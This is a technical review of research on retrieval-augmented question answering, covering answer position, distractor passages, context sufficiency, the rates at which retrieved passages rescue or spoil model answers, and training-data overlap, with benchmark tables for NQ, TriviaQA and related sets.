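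*Lost in the Middle* is best known for finding that accuracy depends on where the answer appears in the prompt. With 20 documents, GPT-3.5-Turbo scored 75.8% when the document containing the answer came first, 53.8% when it came tenth and 63.2% when it came last. The 53.8% is below the model's closed-book score, and the instruction to use only the search results may have contributed to this.

For Claude-1.3 and MPT, however, adding distractors lowered scores much more than moving the answer did. Even with the answer in the best position, nine distractors lowered Claude's score by 13.2 points and MPT's by 21.7, while moving the answer never changed either score by more than about 5 points. Most of the drop came from the first few distractors, as adding another 20 lowered the four models' best scores by only 3 to 6 points.

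Several follow-up tests suggest that the position effect holds beyond the original set-up. It persisted when Liu and colleagues used random Wikipedia passages as distractors, although all the models then scored higher. It also persisted when they shuffled the distractors and told the model so, and when they tested GPT-4 on 500 of the questions. Putting the question both before and after the documents made little difference.

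Training may explain the pattern. *Lost in the Middle: An Emergent Property from Information Retrieval Demands in LLMs* (2025) found that training on tasks that require recall over a long stretch of text favours the beginning, while training on tasks that depend on recent text favours the end. Training on both produced the dip in the middle.

### Whether newer models still lose the answer

On simple questions, newer models mostly no longer show a dip in accuracy when the answer is in the middle of the prompt. *Retrieval Quality at Context Limit* (2025) found no dip in Gemini 2.5 Flash, even in very long prompts. A model without the dip can still use parts of the prompt poorly. *Positional Biases Shift as Inputs Approach Context Window Limits* (2025) found that the dip vanishes as a prompt nears the maximum length because accuracy is no longer higher when the answer is near the beginning.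 *HELMET* (2024) tested models on NQ and TriviaQA, among other tasks, with prompts of up to 128,000 tokens. The models generally did best when the answer was near the end, and in long prompts they often did better with it in the middle than at the start.

Distractors remain a problem on hard questions. Pham, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *SealQA*, placed one useful web page among 12, 20 or 30 misleading ones. GPT-4.1-mini's accuracy hardly depended on the page's position. With the useful page first, its accuracy fell from 32.7% with 12 distractors to 29.5% with 30, while GPT-4o-mini's fell from 24.0% to 3.9%. These questions are much harder than NQ's, because the researchers kept revising them until several models failed. Even with only the useful pages, GPT-4.1 scored 48.0%. The prompts also grew from about 28,000 to 70,000 tokens, so some of the decline may be due to length.

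Cuconasu, Filice and colleagues (2025), in *Do RAG Systems Suffer From Positional Bias?*, give better evidence for ordinary questions. They drew samples of 500 from NQ, TriviaQA and PopQA, a set of questions that includes many obscure subjects, and had Claude 3.7 Sonnet grade the answers. They also measured how misleading each distractor was. They showed a model the question and one passage, told it to reply "NO-RESPONSE" if the passage held no answer, and calculated

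distracting effect = 1 − P("NO-RESPONSE" | question, passage)

A passage without the answer counted as a hard distractor if this value exceeded 0.8, and as a weak one if it was below 0.2. With one relevant passage among four weak distractors, Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy ranged from 79.0% to 82.7% depending on position. Replacing one weak distractor with a hard one lowered accuracy by about 6 points on average, and by slightly more when the hard distractor came last, next to the question.

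Order mattered even less in real search results. Cuconasu and colleagues arranged the top five passages in several ways, including one that put the highest-ranked passages in the positions the model uses best. None did significantly better than a random order. They attribute this to a good retriever ranking both relevant passages and hard distractors near the top, so any arrangement that favours one also favours the other.

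Better retrievers also bring in more hard distractors. On NQ, 73.2% of questions had at least one hard distractor among the top ten passages from a dense retriever, compared with 55.4% for BM25. On TriviaQA the figures were 42.6% and 36.6%, perhaps because the extra clues in a quiz question make it easier to rule out a passage about the wrong subject. *Long-Context LLMs Meet RAG* (2024) shows the same ranking of retrievers in a case study of just one sampled question. Even so, Qwen2.5-7B averaged 68.0% over the three datasets with five dense passages and 51.2% with five from BM25, so retrieving the answer more often outweighed the extra distraction.

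For the strongest models of 2026, missing a needed page seems to lower scores far more than including a few unneeded ones. *VELD-QA* (2026) compared answers from the right pages of visual documents with answers from the top three search results. Claude models and GPT-6 Astra scored only 1.9 to 4.2 points lower with the search results than with the right pages alone when the results included every page needed, but 35 to 39 points lower when a needed page was missing.

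Older models can still be distracted even when the search has found everything they need. Under that condition, Gemini 2.5 Flash lost 25.9 points and Gemini 2.5 Pro lost 19.9. In 87% of these errors, the model cited the right page but took the wrong value from it. Reading charts and tables is harder than copying a name from a paragraph, so losses on NQ would probably be smaller.

*The Bottleneck Is Retrieval, Not Reading* (2026) supports the same conclusion for text. Three open-weight models scored 28 to 35 points higher when given the right article among 20 distractors than when given ten passages from an ordinary search.

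### Passages that mention the answer without supporting it

Oracle tests and retrieval scores often rely on checking whether the passage contains the reference answer. In *Sufficient Context*, Joren, Zhang and colleagues (2024) proposed a stricter test. They call the context, or all the text supplied with a question, sufficient if it supports a plausible answer. That answer need not be correct, so the test doesn't require a reference answer. If the question asks which country Ali lives in, "Ali lives in Paris" is insufficient because there is also a Paris in Texas. Adding that he took a train from Paris to Marseille makes the context sufficient.

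People used this definition to label 115 question-context pairs from NQ and three other question sets. Joren and colleagues then tried several automatic methods on the same pairs. Checking whether the context contained the reference answer had a precision of 0.870 and a recall of 0.758. About 54 contexts contained the reference answer, but 7 of those were insufficient, and another 15 were sufficient without containing it. The check therefore understated how often the context was sufficient in this sample. The sample was deliberately difficult, with closely related text in many of the insufficient contexts, so the error rate may be lower elsewhere. Gemini 1.5 Pro, given one worked example, matched the human labels 93% of the time without seeing the reference answer.

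The table shows how models answered the same questions, by human label. The remaining replies declined to answer.

| Model | Sufficient: right | Sufficient: wrong | Insufficient: right | Insufficient: wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 85.7 | 3.2 | 9.6 | 36.5 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 84.1 | 14.3 | 9.6 | 40.4 |
| GPT-4o | 82.5 | 12.7 | 23.1 | 15.4 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 71.4 | 25.4 | 9.6 | 34.6 |

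Each column covers only 50 to 60 questions, so one answer changes a score by nearly two points, and the top three models are effectively tied on sufficient contexts. The difference between the two kinds of context is far too large to be chance. Even with enough information in the prompt, these models did not correctly answer about one question in six.

An insufficient context can still help. On three other question sets, the strongest models answered 35–62% of questions correctly from contexts that Gemini had labelled insufficient. Joren and colleagues attribute most of these successes to knowledge the models already had, and some to lucky guesses on yes-or-no questions. But some correct answers remained after they removed every question that the model could answer closed-book. In those cases, the context may have supplied one fact that the model combined with another from memory, or clarified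 an ambiguous question.

This complicates the second measure of parametric knowledge in *Toward Robust RALMs*, because some correct answers may depend on passages that do not contain the answer. The problem is probably smaller on NQ and TriviaQA, where most questions ask for a single fact.

Supplying passages also makes models answer more often, which can inflate the gain. On FreshQA, a set of questions whose answers may change over time, Gemini 1.5 Pro declined every question closed-book but only 18.6% with passages. Its closed-book score was therefore zero even if it could have answered some questions correctly, and every correct open-book answer counted towards the gain. A fair comparison would require an answer in both conditions or report refusals separately.

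### How many passages to supply

An extra passage may bring in the answer, but it may also distract the model from an answer it already has. Let *r* be the share of questions for which the passages contain the answer, *a* the model's accuracy on those questions, and *b* its accuracy on the rest. Then

open-book accuracy = *r* × *a* + (1 − *r*) × *b*

If *r* is 80%, *a* is 70% and *b* is 20%, accuracy is 60%. If more passages raise *r* to 85% and nothing else changes, accuracy rises to 62.5%. But if the added distractors also lower *a* to 67%, accuracy falls back to about 60%.

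In early tests, passages beyond the first few helped little. Ram and colleagues got most of LLaMA's gain from one or two passages, but they capped prompts at 1,024 tokens, which leaves room for only a handful. Liu and colleagues gave models up to 50 retrieved documents. Going from 20 to 50 raised NQ accuracy by only about 1.5 points for GPT-3.5-Turbo and 1 point for Claude-1.3, even though the larger sets contained answers to more of the questions.

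In results from Cuconasu and colleagues, a second set of five passages adds little when the retriever is good. The scores below are averages over NQ, TriviaQA and PopQA, using a dense retriever and a second model that re-ranked its results.

| Model | Closed-book | 5 passages | 10 passages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 44.5 | 68.5 | 70.2 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 49.1 | 65.8 | 64.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 59.6 | 69.1 | 68.5 |
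| Llama 3.3 70B | 72.1 | 74.3 | 75.1 |

Moving from five passages to ten raised the scores of two models and lowered those of the other two, in each case by less than 2 points. Over the same range, the share of NQ questions with a hard distractor rose from 60.6% to 76.0%. With BM25 alone, a weaker retriever, Qwen2.5-7B gained more, rising from 51.2% to 54.7%, presumably because the first five passages more often lacked the answer.

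In their main tests, Dong and colleagues also found that the Qwen3 models did at least as well with ten passages as with five. Giving current models a few more passages therefore seems fairly safe, even if it helps little.

Much longer prompts can hurt performance even when a model can find all the relevant information and has nothing to distract it. Under these conditions in *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval* (2025), the performance of five models fell by 13.9% to 85% as prompts grew. The larger losses may not apply to simple factual questions, because the tests also covered mathematics and coding, and ten Wikipedia passages come to only about 1,500 tokens. For longer prompts, the paper suggests having the model repeat the relevant evidence before it answers, which turns a long task into a short one.

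## Which questions passages rescue and which they spoil

Passages correct some of a model's answers and spoil others, and the gain shows only the net effect. To separate the two effects, researchers divide questions into known ones, which the model answers correctly without passages, and unknown ones, which it gets wrong. The rescue rate, *R*, is the share of unknown questions that the model gets right with passages. The loss rate, *L*, is the share of known questions that it gets wrong with passages. *When Iterative RAG Beats Ideal Evidence* (2026) calls the loss rate the "Parametric Suppression Rate".

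Let *C* be closed-book accuracy as a fraction. With passages, the model keeps *C* × (1 − *L*) of its right answers and adds (1 − *C*) × *R* new ones. Subtracting *C* from the total gives

gain = (1 − *C*) × *R* − *C* × *L*

Dong and colleagues found that passages corrected 12.3% of Qwen3-32B's answers on NQ and introduced errors in 12.5%, so the two effects nearly cancelled out. The rescue rate is 12.3 / 65.2, or 19% of the answers that were wrong without passages, and the loss rate is 12.5 / 34.8, or 36% of those that were right.

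### How many losses a model can afford

The gain is zero when *L* = *R* × (1 − *C*) / *C*. Above that loss rate, passages lower the overall score. The table gives the break-even loss rate for several models, assuming that passages rescue 30% of unknown questions. The closed-book scores for GPT-4 come from Ren and colleagues, those for GPT-5.2 from Ma and Hewitt, and the rest from *Beyond Math and Code* (2026). The three sources scored answers differently, so the table illustrates the formula but is not a ranking of the models.

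| Model | NQ, closed-book | NQ, break-even loss rate | TriviaQA, closed-book | TriviaQA, break-even loss rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 24.8 | 91% | 52.3 | 27% |
| Qwen3-14B | 33.2 | 60% | 65.8 | 16% |
| GPT-4 | 34.6 | 57% | 75.8 | 10% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 44.9 | 37% | 74.7 | 10% |
| GPT-5.2 | 57.0 | 23% | 90.8 | 3% |

Passages can lower a strong model's accuracy on TriviaQA because the model has many right answers to spoil and few wrong ones to correct. If passages corrected 30% of GPT-4's wrong answers on each dataset, spoiling about 19% of its right answers would reproduce its fall on TriviaQA, while spoiling 31% would still produce its 9-point gain on NQ. Passages could therefore have spoiled a larger share of its right answers on NQ than on TriviaQA, even though they raised its accuracy on NQ.

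Passages are less risky for weak models. If closed-book accuracy *C* is below 23% and passages rescue 30% of unknown questions, the model's score will not fall even if they spoil every known answer. LLaMA 7B scored 10.3% on NQ without passages, so they could lower its score by at most 10.3 points.

The 30% rescue rate is an assumption, and the true rate probably falls as models improve, because the questions a strong model still misses are likely to be obscure or to have faulty reference answers that no passage can fix. A lower rescue rate would reduce the strong model's break-even loss rate even further.

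### Small models that lost more than they gained

*Can Small Language Models Use What They Retrieve?* (Pandey, 2026) directly measured how often passages rescue answers and how often they spoil them, and found that passages made small models worse. The study tested SmolLM2 (360 million parameters), Qwen2.5 (1.5, 3 and 7 billion) and Llama 3.1 (8 billion) on 500 questions from NQ and 500 from HotpotQA, whose questions require combining several facts. It compared results with no passages, passages retrieved by BM25, passages retrieved by the dense retriever E5-large-v2, and an oracle passage.

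The table gives the rates for the four smaller models in percent and the net change in percentage points. Pandey scored answers by exact match. The oracle net changes for the three smallest models are calculated with the formula above.

| Model | Known questions | Dense: rescue | Dense: loss | Dense: net | Oracle: rescue | Oracle: loss | Oracle: net |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM2 360M | 1.3 | 0.0 | 100.0 | −1.3 | 0.0 | 100.0 | −1.3 |
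| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 9.0 | 4.6 | 64.0 | −1.6 | 10.0 | 57.0 | +4.0 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 13.6 | 6.2 | 53.6 | −1.9 | 12.8 | 45.6 | +4.9 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 18.5 | 8.0 | 51.2 | −2.9 | 14.6 | 41.6 | +4.2 |

With dense retrieval, the 7-billion-parameter model gains 6.5 points (0.815 × 8.0) on questions it did not know and loses 9.5 (0.185 × 51.2) on questions it knew, a net loss of about 3 points. The net figures are approximate because the known shares seem to come from all 1,000 questions and the rates from the 756 that had an oracle passage. The loss rate for the smallest model is based on only 11 known questions.

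On a shorter test of 200 NQ questions, Llama 3.1's score fell from 24.0% without passages to 17.5% with passages from dense retrieval and 16.5% with passages from BM25.

Pandey concludes that the main problem for models of this size is using passages, not finding them. Even with an oracle passage, the 7-billion-parameter model failed on 85% of the questions it couldn't answer alone. Oracle passages also spoiled nearly as many known answers as ordinary search results did. For the 1.5- and 3-billion-parameter models, the difference between the two kinds of passage was not statistically significant, so Pandey suspects that the mere presence of extra text spoils the answers.

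An automatic classification of the 2,588 failures with oracle passages supports the same conclusion. In 61% of the 7-billion-parameter model's failures, the answer had no meaningful overlap with the passage. In another 24%, the model declined to answer.

### Why other small models gained so much

These results conflict with almost every earlier test of models this size. In *Search-R1*, Jin, Zeng and colleagues (2025) tested two of the same Qwen2.5 models before training them to search. They also scored answers by exact match and used a retriever from the same E5 family, with three passages per question.

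| Model | NQ, closed → open | TriviaQA, closed → open | HotpotQA, closed → open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B | 10.6 → 34.8 | 28.8 → 54.4 | 14.9 → 25.5 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 13.4 → 34.9 | 40.8 → 58.5 | 18.3 → 29.9 |

A gain of 21.5 points on NQ requires a rescue rate of at least 25% (21.5 / 86.6), even if the passages spoiled no questions. That is three times the rate Pandey found for the same model.

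Pandey searched only 500,000 passages, about 2% of English Wikipedia, whereas Jin and colleagues searched the full 2018 Wikipedia collection. Pandey reports that the top five passages from dense retrieval contained the answer for 16.3% of questions. That figure appears to be an average that includes PopQA, a third question set for which the search never found an answer and which Pandey left out of the main test. The rates for the two sets in the main test were 28.2% on NQ and 20.8% on HotpotQA.

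Even after correction, Pandey's dense retriever found the answer for only 38.2% of NQ questions with 20 passages, against 78.4% for DPR on the full collection. The top five passages contained the answer for about 245 of the 1,000 questions, so a perfect reader could have rescued only about a third of the 756 questions in the table.

Many of Pandey's oracle passages probably didn't answer the question. A passage qualified if it came from the same 2% sample of Wikipedia's articles and contained the reference answer as a string of text. Such a passage existed for 756 of the 1,000 questions. A sample that small is very unlikely to include a relevant article for three quarters of the questions, so many of these passages must have contained the right words by chance. For example, any passage that mentions Denmark would qualify for the question of which country the Jutland Peninsula is in.

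If so, many of the refusals and "irrelevant" answers were reasonable responses to an irrelevant passage. Pandey checked the oracle passages by dropping the lowest-scoring 15%, which changed accuracy by at most one point, but that check would not reveal a fault that affected most of the passages.

Tests with better evidence give very different results. In *Not One Belief*, Tran (2026) gave Qwen2.5-7B and three other models a single sentence from the documents that TriviaQA supplies for each question. Each model was tested only on questions it had answered wrong twice. The best-ranked sentence containing the answer corrected 67% of Qwen2.5-7B's errors and 68–76% of the other models' errors, while the best-ranked sentence without the answer corrected 2–12%. The scoring was more lenient than Pandey's and a sentence is easier to read than a passage, but these advantages seem too small to explain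 the difference between 67% and 14.6%.

Much smaller models can also use a passage that supports the answer. In *Retrieval Helps or Hurts?*, Maekawa, Iso and colleagues (2024) chose passages with a model that checks whether a text supports a stated fact. Flan-T5-small, with 60 million parameters, answered 78.1% of the questions correctly with these passages. Models in the T5 family were trained in question answering, and SmolLM2 may not have been. Still, the result contradicts Pandey's suggestion that open-book prompting doesn't work at all below about a billion parameters.

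Small models make reading errors. Maekawa and colleagues gave Flan-T5-small a passage describing Susanna Wesley as the daughter of Samuel Annesley and Mary White, and the mother of John and Charles Wesley. When asked for Charles Wesley's mother, the model answered "Mary White". They found that small models tend to pick a name that appears close to the question's words in the passage.

### What drives the high loss rate

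A poor collection explains the low rescue rate, but a model could in principle ignore irrelevant passages and keep its own answer. Pandey's default prompt, "Answer based on the provided context", may be one reason this doesn't happen, since a model following it literally could disregard what it learned in training.

*In RAG We Trust?* (2026) tested a model that had to answer only from the supplied text. With three true but off-topic passages, the model declined to answer in all 147 runs, although it scored 83.7% closed-book on the same kind of question. Asked which team Kaepernick played for, it answered "San Francisco 49ers" without passages and "Not enough information" with them. Even with ordinary search results, it scored about six points lower than it did closed-book.

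The instruction cannot be the whole explanation, though. Pandey also tried a permissive prompt that told Qwen2.5-3B to use the passages only if they helped. On a pilot set of 200 questions, the model scored 12.5% with this prompt, 12.0% with the default prompt and 19.5% without passages. On the questions whose passages contained the answer's words, it scored 28.6% with the permissive prompt and 37.1% without passages.

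Exact match also inflates the loss rate, because it counts a known answer as lost if the model gives a longer version of it after seeing a passage. In Pandey's test, a model replied that the Eiffel Tower was constructed between 1887 and 1889, and exact match rejected this because the reference answer was just "1889". Accepting wordy or partly matching answers would raise the 7-billion-parameter model's oracle rescue rate from 14.6% to about 21% and should also lower its loss rate.

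Another distortion comes from using one closed-book answer to decide what a model knows. Suppose a model always answers 10% of the questions correctly, gets another 20% right half the time, and never gets the rest. On a first closed-book run it scores 20%, and half of those right answers are lucky. On a second closed-book run it misses half of the lucky ones and gets as many new ones right. Chance alone therefore produces a loss rate of 25% and a rescue rate of about 6%.

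The two errors cancel in the gain, which is zero in this example, but they make both rates look higher than they are. A model that always picks its most probable answer gives the same answer on identical runs, but a harmless change to the prompt can still change that answer when another is almost as probable. *The Illusion of Robustness* (2026) reports that irrelevant text flips individual answers even when average accuracy hides it. The paper uses split-sample estimates, which here would mean sorting questions into known and unknown with one set of answers and measuring the rates with another.

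Tran had Qwen2.5-7B answer 200 TriviaQA questions, and it got 119 right. After a follow-up message that called its answer wrong, without offering an alternative or a document, the model changed 71 of the 119 right answers to wrong ones and corrected 12 of the 81 wrong ones. When it was instead asked to answer again, and to change its answer only if it was sure it had been wrong, it spoiled 5 right answers and corrected none. Supplying a passage may likewise spoil some right answers because it seems to be a cue to reconsider, whatever the passage contains.

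Loss rates were also high in Tran's test, where a retrieved sentence without the answer spoiled up to 70% of a model's right answers. *IRB* (2026) found that no model scored perfectly even on questions where its closed-book answer and the retrieved documents were both right. Pandey's loss rates are therefore believable for small models that receive mostly irrelevant text. Pandey's low rescue rates are much weaker evidence of what such models can do with good passages.

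### Famous and obscure subjects

Older studies tried to predict from the question whether passages would help, and settled on the fame of its subject as the predictor. *When Not to Trust Language Models* introduced PopQA, a set of 14,000 template questions such as "Who was the director of [film]?", and measured a subject's popularity by its monthly Wikipedia page views. The table sorts the answers that a 2022 version of GPT-3 gave with and without one passage from a dense retriever. The figures in brackets are the share of cases in which the passage contained the answer.

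| | Right with passage | Wrong with passage |
|---|---|---|
| Right without passage | 24% (83%) | 10% (14%) |
| Wrong without passage | 17% (88%) | 49% (11%) |

For every 100 questions, the model answered 34 correctly without passages. Adding passages rescued 17 of the 66 it had missed (a rescue rate of 26%) and spoiled 10 of the 34 it had answered correctly (a loss rate of 29%), for a net gain of 7 points. Both rates depended heavily on whether the search returned a passage containing the answer, which it did in 88% of rescues but only 14% of losses.

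Popularity mattered because it affected how well the model could answer without a passage. On the 4,000 questions about the least popular subjects, closed-book accuracy was 15% for a model with 6 billion parameters, 16% for one with 20 billion and 19% for GPT-3. A model with 2.7 billion parameters and a retrieved passage did better than GPT-3 alone. On questions about the most popular subjects, passages helped GPT-3 little or lowered its accuracy.

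This suggested searching only when the subject's page views fall below a threshold, which the researchers set separately for each type of question. The best version, which combined retrieved passages with background text written by GPT-3 itself, reached 46.5%, 5.3 points above the best method that treated all questions alike. Small models gained little from this because they needed passages for nearly every question.

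Page views measure how popular a subject is, but not how well known each fact about it is. Maekawa and colleagues therefore built WiTQA, a set of 14,837 questions, and counted how often the introductions to Wikipedia articles mention each question's subject together with its relation, such as where a person studied. They tested ten models, from Flan-T5-small to GPT-4, with one passage per question.

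Large models did well on questions about frequently stated facts, even when the subjects were little known. Passages from a search often lowered their scores on these questions. For example, GPT-3.5 correctly answered that George H. W. Bush attended Yale, but changed its answer to Texas A&M after receiving a passage about his presidential library, which is on that university's campus. The GPT models also often replied that the context did not provide the information, although the prompt did not forbid them to use their own knowledge.

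Rare facts about famous subjects are also hard to retrieve. Many passages mention the subject but few state the fact, so the top passage contained the answer less than 60% of the time. Passages still tend to help on NQ, where most subjects are popular, possibly because many questions ask for minor details that a model may not know even when it knows the subject well.

Retrieved passages generally helped every model with facts that were rare in both senses. Passages known to support the answer helped however popular the fact was, so the losses on popular facts came mainly from failed searches. A rule based on the two counts improved accuracy by 10.1% for GPT-3.5 and 8.1% for GPT-4. GPT-4 needed a search for 27.7% of the questions, compared with 43.0% for Llama-2-70B.

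Such thresholds become outdated quickly because newer models store more facts. Fame still matters, as Calderon and colleagues' results for Gemini-3-Pro show, but a rule fitted to GPT-4 in 2024 would probably trigger too many searches for a 2026 model.

### Predicting the gain for each question

Dado and colleagues tried to predict the gain for individual questions using more than the question itself. They defined it as a logarithm of a ratio:

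gain = log [ (quality with passages + ε) / (quality without passages + ε) ]

Quality is the answer's score, and ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. For many questions the gain was close to zero. The predictors were trained on 24,000 questions from each dataset and tested on 3,600 others. The table gives the correlation between predicted and actual gain for Falcon3-10B with BM25 passages, using one of the study's measures of similarity to the reference answer. A correlation of 1 would be perfect, and 0 would be useless.

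| Information available to the predictor | NQ | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|
| Rarity of the question's words | 0.14 | −0.05 |
| Question and passages | 0.45 | 0.30 |
| Falcon's internal state before it answers | 0.53 | 0.55 |
| Question, passages and both finished answers | 0.71 | 0.87 |

The passages alone don't show whether the model can answer the question without them. That probably explains why the second predictor does worse on TriviaQA, where Falcon can answer more of the questions closed-book, and why access to the model's internal state helps so much there.

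The third predictor, Internal Prober, keeps Falcon's weights fixed and adds two small trained components, one for the question alone and one for the question with passages. Each estimates how good the answer will be before Falcon writes it, and the difference between the estimates is the predicted gain from the passages. This avoids most of the computation needed to write and compare two answers.

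A system can then supply passages only when the predicted gain is positive. The next table compares this policy, using Internal Prober, with never supplying passages and always supplying them. "Best possible" means choosing the better of the two answers for every question, which requires knowing the reference answer. Scores run from 0 to 1.

| Model, retriever and score | Dataset | Never | Always | Selective | Best possible |
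|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon3-10B, BM25, GPT-4o grader | NQ | 0.380 | 0.477 | 0.501 | 0.558 |
| | TriviaQA | 0.623 | 0.764 | 0.782 | 0.821 |
| Falcon3-10B, dense, entailment | NQ | 0.309 | 0.536 | 0.536 | 0.586 |
| | TriviaQA | 0.607 | 0.752 | 0.757 | 0.808 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, BM25, entailment | NQ | 0.439 | 0.329 | 0.455 | 0.538 |
| | TriviaQA | 0.680 | 0.636 | 0.712 | 0.779 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, dense, entailment | NQ | 0.442 | 0.497 | 0.531 | 0.611 |
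| | TriviaQA | 0.678 | 0.706 | 0.736 | 0.797 |

Selection helps most when passages hurt performance a lot. BM25 passages lower Llama's entailment scores, and in that setting the selective policy beats both alternatives. With dense retrieval, Falcon gains nothing from selection on NQ and almost nothing on TriviaQA.

Subtracting the "never" score in the table from the best possible score gives the total improvement from passages, and subtracting the "always" score gives the total damage. For Falcon under the GPT-4o grader, passages added 17.8 points and removed 8.1 on NQ, and added 19.8 and removed 5.7 on TriviaQA. If the grader had marked every answer either right or wrong, the rescue and loss rates would be 29% and 21% on NQ, and 53% and 9% on TriviaQA. Falcon's unusually large gain on TriviaQA reflects both more rescues and fewer losses.

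The best possible score somewhat overstates what selection could achieve, because it takes the better of two attempts. Taking the better of two closed-book answers would also raise the score, if the prompt's wording varied a little between them. Dado and colleagues tested only models with 8 to 10 billion parameters, and their predictors need thousands of questions with reference answers for training.

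Checking the passage instead of the model has a similar limitation. In Tran's tests, a filter that kept only evidence containing the reference answer reduced the harm on TriviaQA. A real system wouldn't have that answer, and a filter that worked without it corrected few errors.

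## Passages that repeat what the model was trained on

Researchers can test whether passages help only by supplying facts the model did not know. They give the model passages that contain little or nothing new to it. Some have taken these passages from the model's own training text, and others have had the model write them. If the score still rises, the passages must also help in some other way.

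A model can be trained on a sentence and retain nothing of it. A passage that repeats the sentence then supplies a fact that the weights lack. A passage that the model wrote cannot do this, because everything in it came from the weights.

### Questions that an open training corpus can answer

Most developers keep their training text secret. *NanoKnow* avoids this problem by using nanochat, a family of small models trained on FineWeb-Edu, a public collection of 97 million educational web documents. For each of the 3,610 NQ-open test questions, the researchers searched the collection with BM25 and checked the top 100 documents for the reference answer. They found it for 73.9% of the questions. Another model, Qwen3-8B, then read the text around each match and judged whether it answered the question. For a question about the subject of Justin Bieber's "Love Yourself", for example, it rejected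 a document that mentions the reference answer, Rihanna, only in passing. The filtering left 66.2% of the questions, or about 2,390.

The labels for which questions the corpus could answer seem reliable. A nanochat model with 1.9 billion parameters scored 19.6% closed-book on the questions labeled answerable and 0.8% on the rest.

The researchers then gave each model about 200 words from a supporting document. The table shows string-matching scores, in percent, for the NQ questions answerable from the corpus.

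| Nanochat models | Closed-book | With training passage |
|---|---|---|
| 561 million parameters (three models) | 0.3–0.4 | 2.1–2.8 |
| 1.9 billion (two models) | 19.6–19.8 | 46.8–51.6 |
| 2.2 billion (three models) | 23.9–25.0 | 47.9–50.3 |

The larger models scored much higher when given passages from their own training corpus, so the presence of a fact in that corpus was not enough for them to answer from memory. Merely having text in the prompt does not explain the gain, because one of the 1.9-billion-parameter models scored 19.8% without a passage and 15.2% with a passage that lacked the answer.

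The smallest models scored below 3% even with the answer in the prompt, so the 2.4-fold improvement that *NanoKnow* reports for them is about one percentage point under the model grader.

The labels describe the full corpus, but a model may not have been trained on all of it. If a training run stopped before the end of the corpus, some supporting documents were not used in training, and the passages for those questions were new to the model.

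### How often the fact appeared in training

In *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge* (2022), Kandpal, Deng and colleagues searched the training text of several open models and counted the documents that mentioned both the main subject of each question and its answer. For a question about Dante's birthplace, they counted documents that mention both Dante and Florence. This count reflects a model's exposure to a fact more directly than Wikipedia page views do, but still only roughly. In a manual check of 300 documents for TriviaQA questions, 33% contained enough information to answer the question and another 27% contained some relevant information.

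The counts predicted accuracy well. BLOOM, an open model with 176 billion parameters, correctly answered about 25% of TriviaQA questions with around 10 relevant documents and more than 55% of those with around 10,000. The trend was the same on NQ, though accuracy was lower overall. Facts that are rare in one corpus also tend to be rare in others. When Kandpal and colleagues ranked TriviaQA questions by their counts in five corpora, the correlations between the rankings were 0.87 to 0.97.

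To check whether questions about rare facts are harder in general, Kandpal and colleagues measured how well people did on NQ. They used questions that five annotators had answered with the Wikipedia text in front of them, and compared each annotator's answer with those of the other four. People did best on the questions with the fewest relevant documents, where the models did worst.

Researchers trained a model with 4.8 billion parameters twice, first on a full web corpus and then on the same corpus with all documents relevant to a sample of TriviaQA questions removed. Accuracy fell sharply on questions that had many relevant documents in the full corpus, but changed little on those with few, which the first model had mostly got wrong. Removing the documents shortened the second training run by about 30%, which may account for a small part of the drop.

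Kandpal and colleagues gave the GPT-Neo models, which have up to 20 billion parameters, the 300 words around the answer in NQ's own Wikipedia page. They kept only questions with at least one relevant document in the training text. The passages raised accuracy most for rare facts, and the models then did better on rare facts than on common ones, as people had. Three BM25 paragraphs also helped at every level of frequency, and most with rare facts. A large gain on an obscure question therefore does not show that the fact was missing from the training text, since the model may have seen it a few times without learning it.

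Kandpal and colleagues also estimated that BLOOM would need more than 10¹⁸ parameters, millions of times its actual size, to match people or a strong retrieval system on NQ questions with fewer than 100 relevant documents. That estimate assumed that only size would change, and it has proved a poor guide to what later models can recall. In Calderon and colleagues' tests, Gemini-3-Pro recalled most of the obscure facts that it had encoded.

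In *NanoKnow*, closed-book accuracy was more than twice as high on questions with more than 50 supporting documents as on questions with one to five. The 561-million-parameter models showed no such trend, since they could answer almost no questions. With a passage in the prompt, accuracy still rose with the number of supporting documents, but more slowly, especially on SQuAD.

This conflicts with Kandpal and colleagues' finding that models with the right passage did worse on common facts. The passages may explain the difference. Kandpal and colleagues used the text in which NQ's annotators had found the answer, while the nanochat models received a stretch of web text around a match. A fact that appears in many documents is more likely to be stated clearly in at least one of them.

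### Whether familiar facts are easier to read

A model might also make better use of a passage if its training data included the fact. *NanoKnow* tests this on SQuAD rather than NQ, because the training corpus has no supporting passages for NQ questions whose answers it doesn't contain. Every SQuAD question comes with its own Wikipedia passage, so the researchers could supply a supporting passage whether or not the answer was in the corpus.

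The five larger models scored 67–72% by string matching on questions whose answers were in the corpus and 55–61% on the others, a gap of 10 to 13 points for each model. The gap was 4 to 6 points when the model grader scored the answers.

*NanoKnow* treats the gap as evidence that stored and supplied knowledge complement each other, but the two groups of questions may differ in other ways. A long or oddly worded reference answer is less likely to appear word for word in the model's reply. It is also less likely to appear that way in the corpus, which puts its question in the unseen group. That would explain why more than half of the gap disappears under a grader that accepts different wording. The rest could reflect prior knowledge or differences in question difficulty.

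### Searching the training data of larger models

Nanochat models are tiny by current standards, and a larger model might absorb its training text so well that repeating it adds nothing. In *Reusing Pre-Training Data at Test Time is a Compute Multiplier*, Fang, Voice and colleagues (2025) trained five models with 6.4 to 77.8 billion parameters, then let each one search its training data at test time. Their main test was MMLU, a large set of multiple-choice exam questions, and they did not use NQ or TriviaQA.

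| Parameters | Closed-book | With retrieval | Errors removed | Compute multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6.4 billion | 48.7 | 60.6 | 23% | 5.3 |
| 12.6 billion | 60.2 | 69.4 | 23% | 7.2 |
| 23.3 billion | 66.2 | 74.1 | 23% | 4.7 |
| 36.8 billion | 71.1 | 77.8 | 23% | 4.2 |
| 77.8 billion | 76.3 | 81.9 | 23% | 2.9 |

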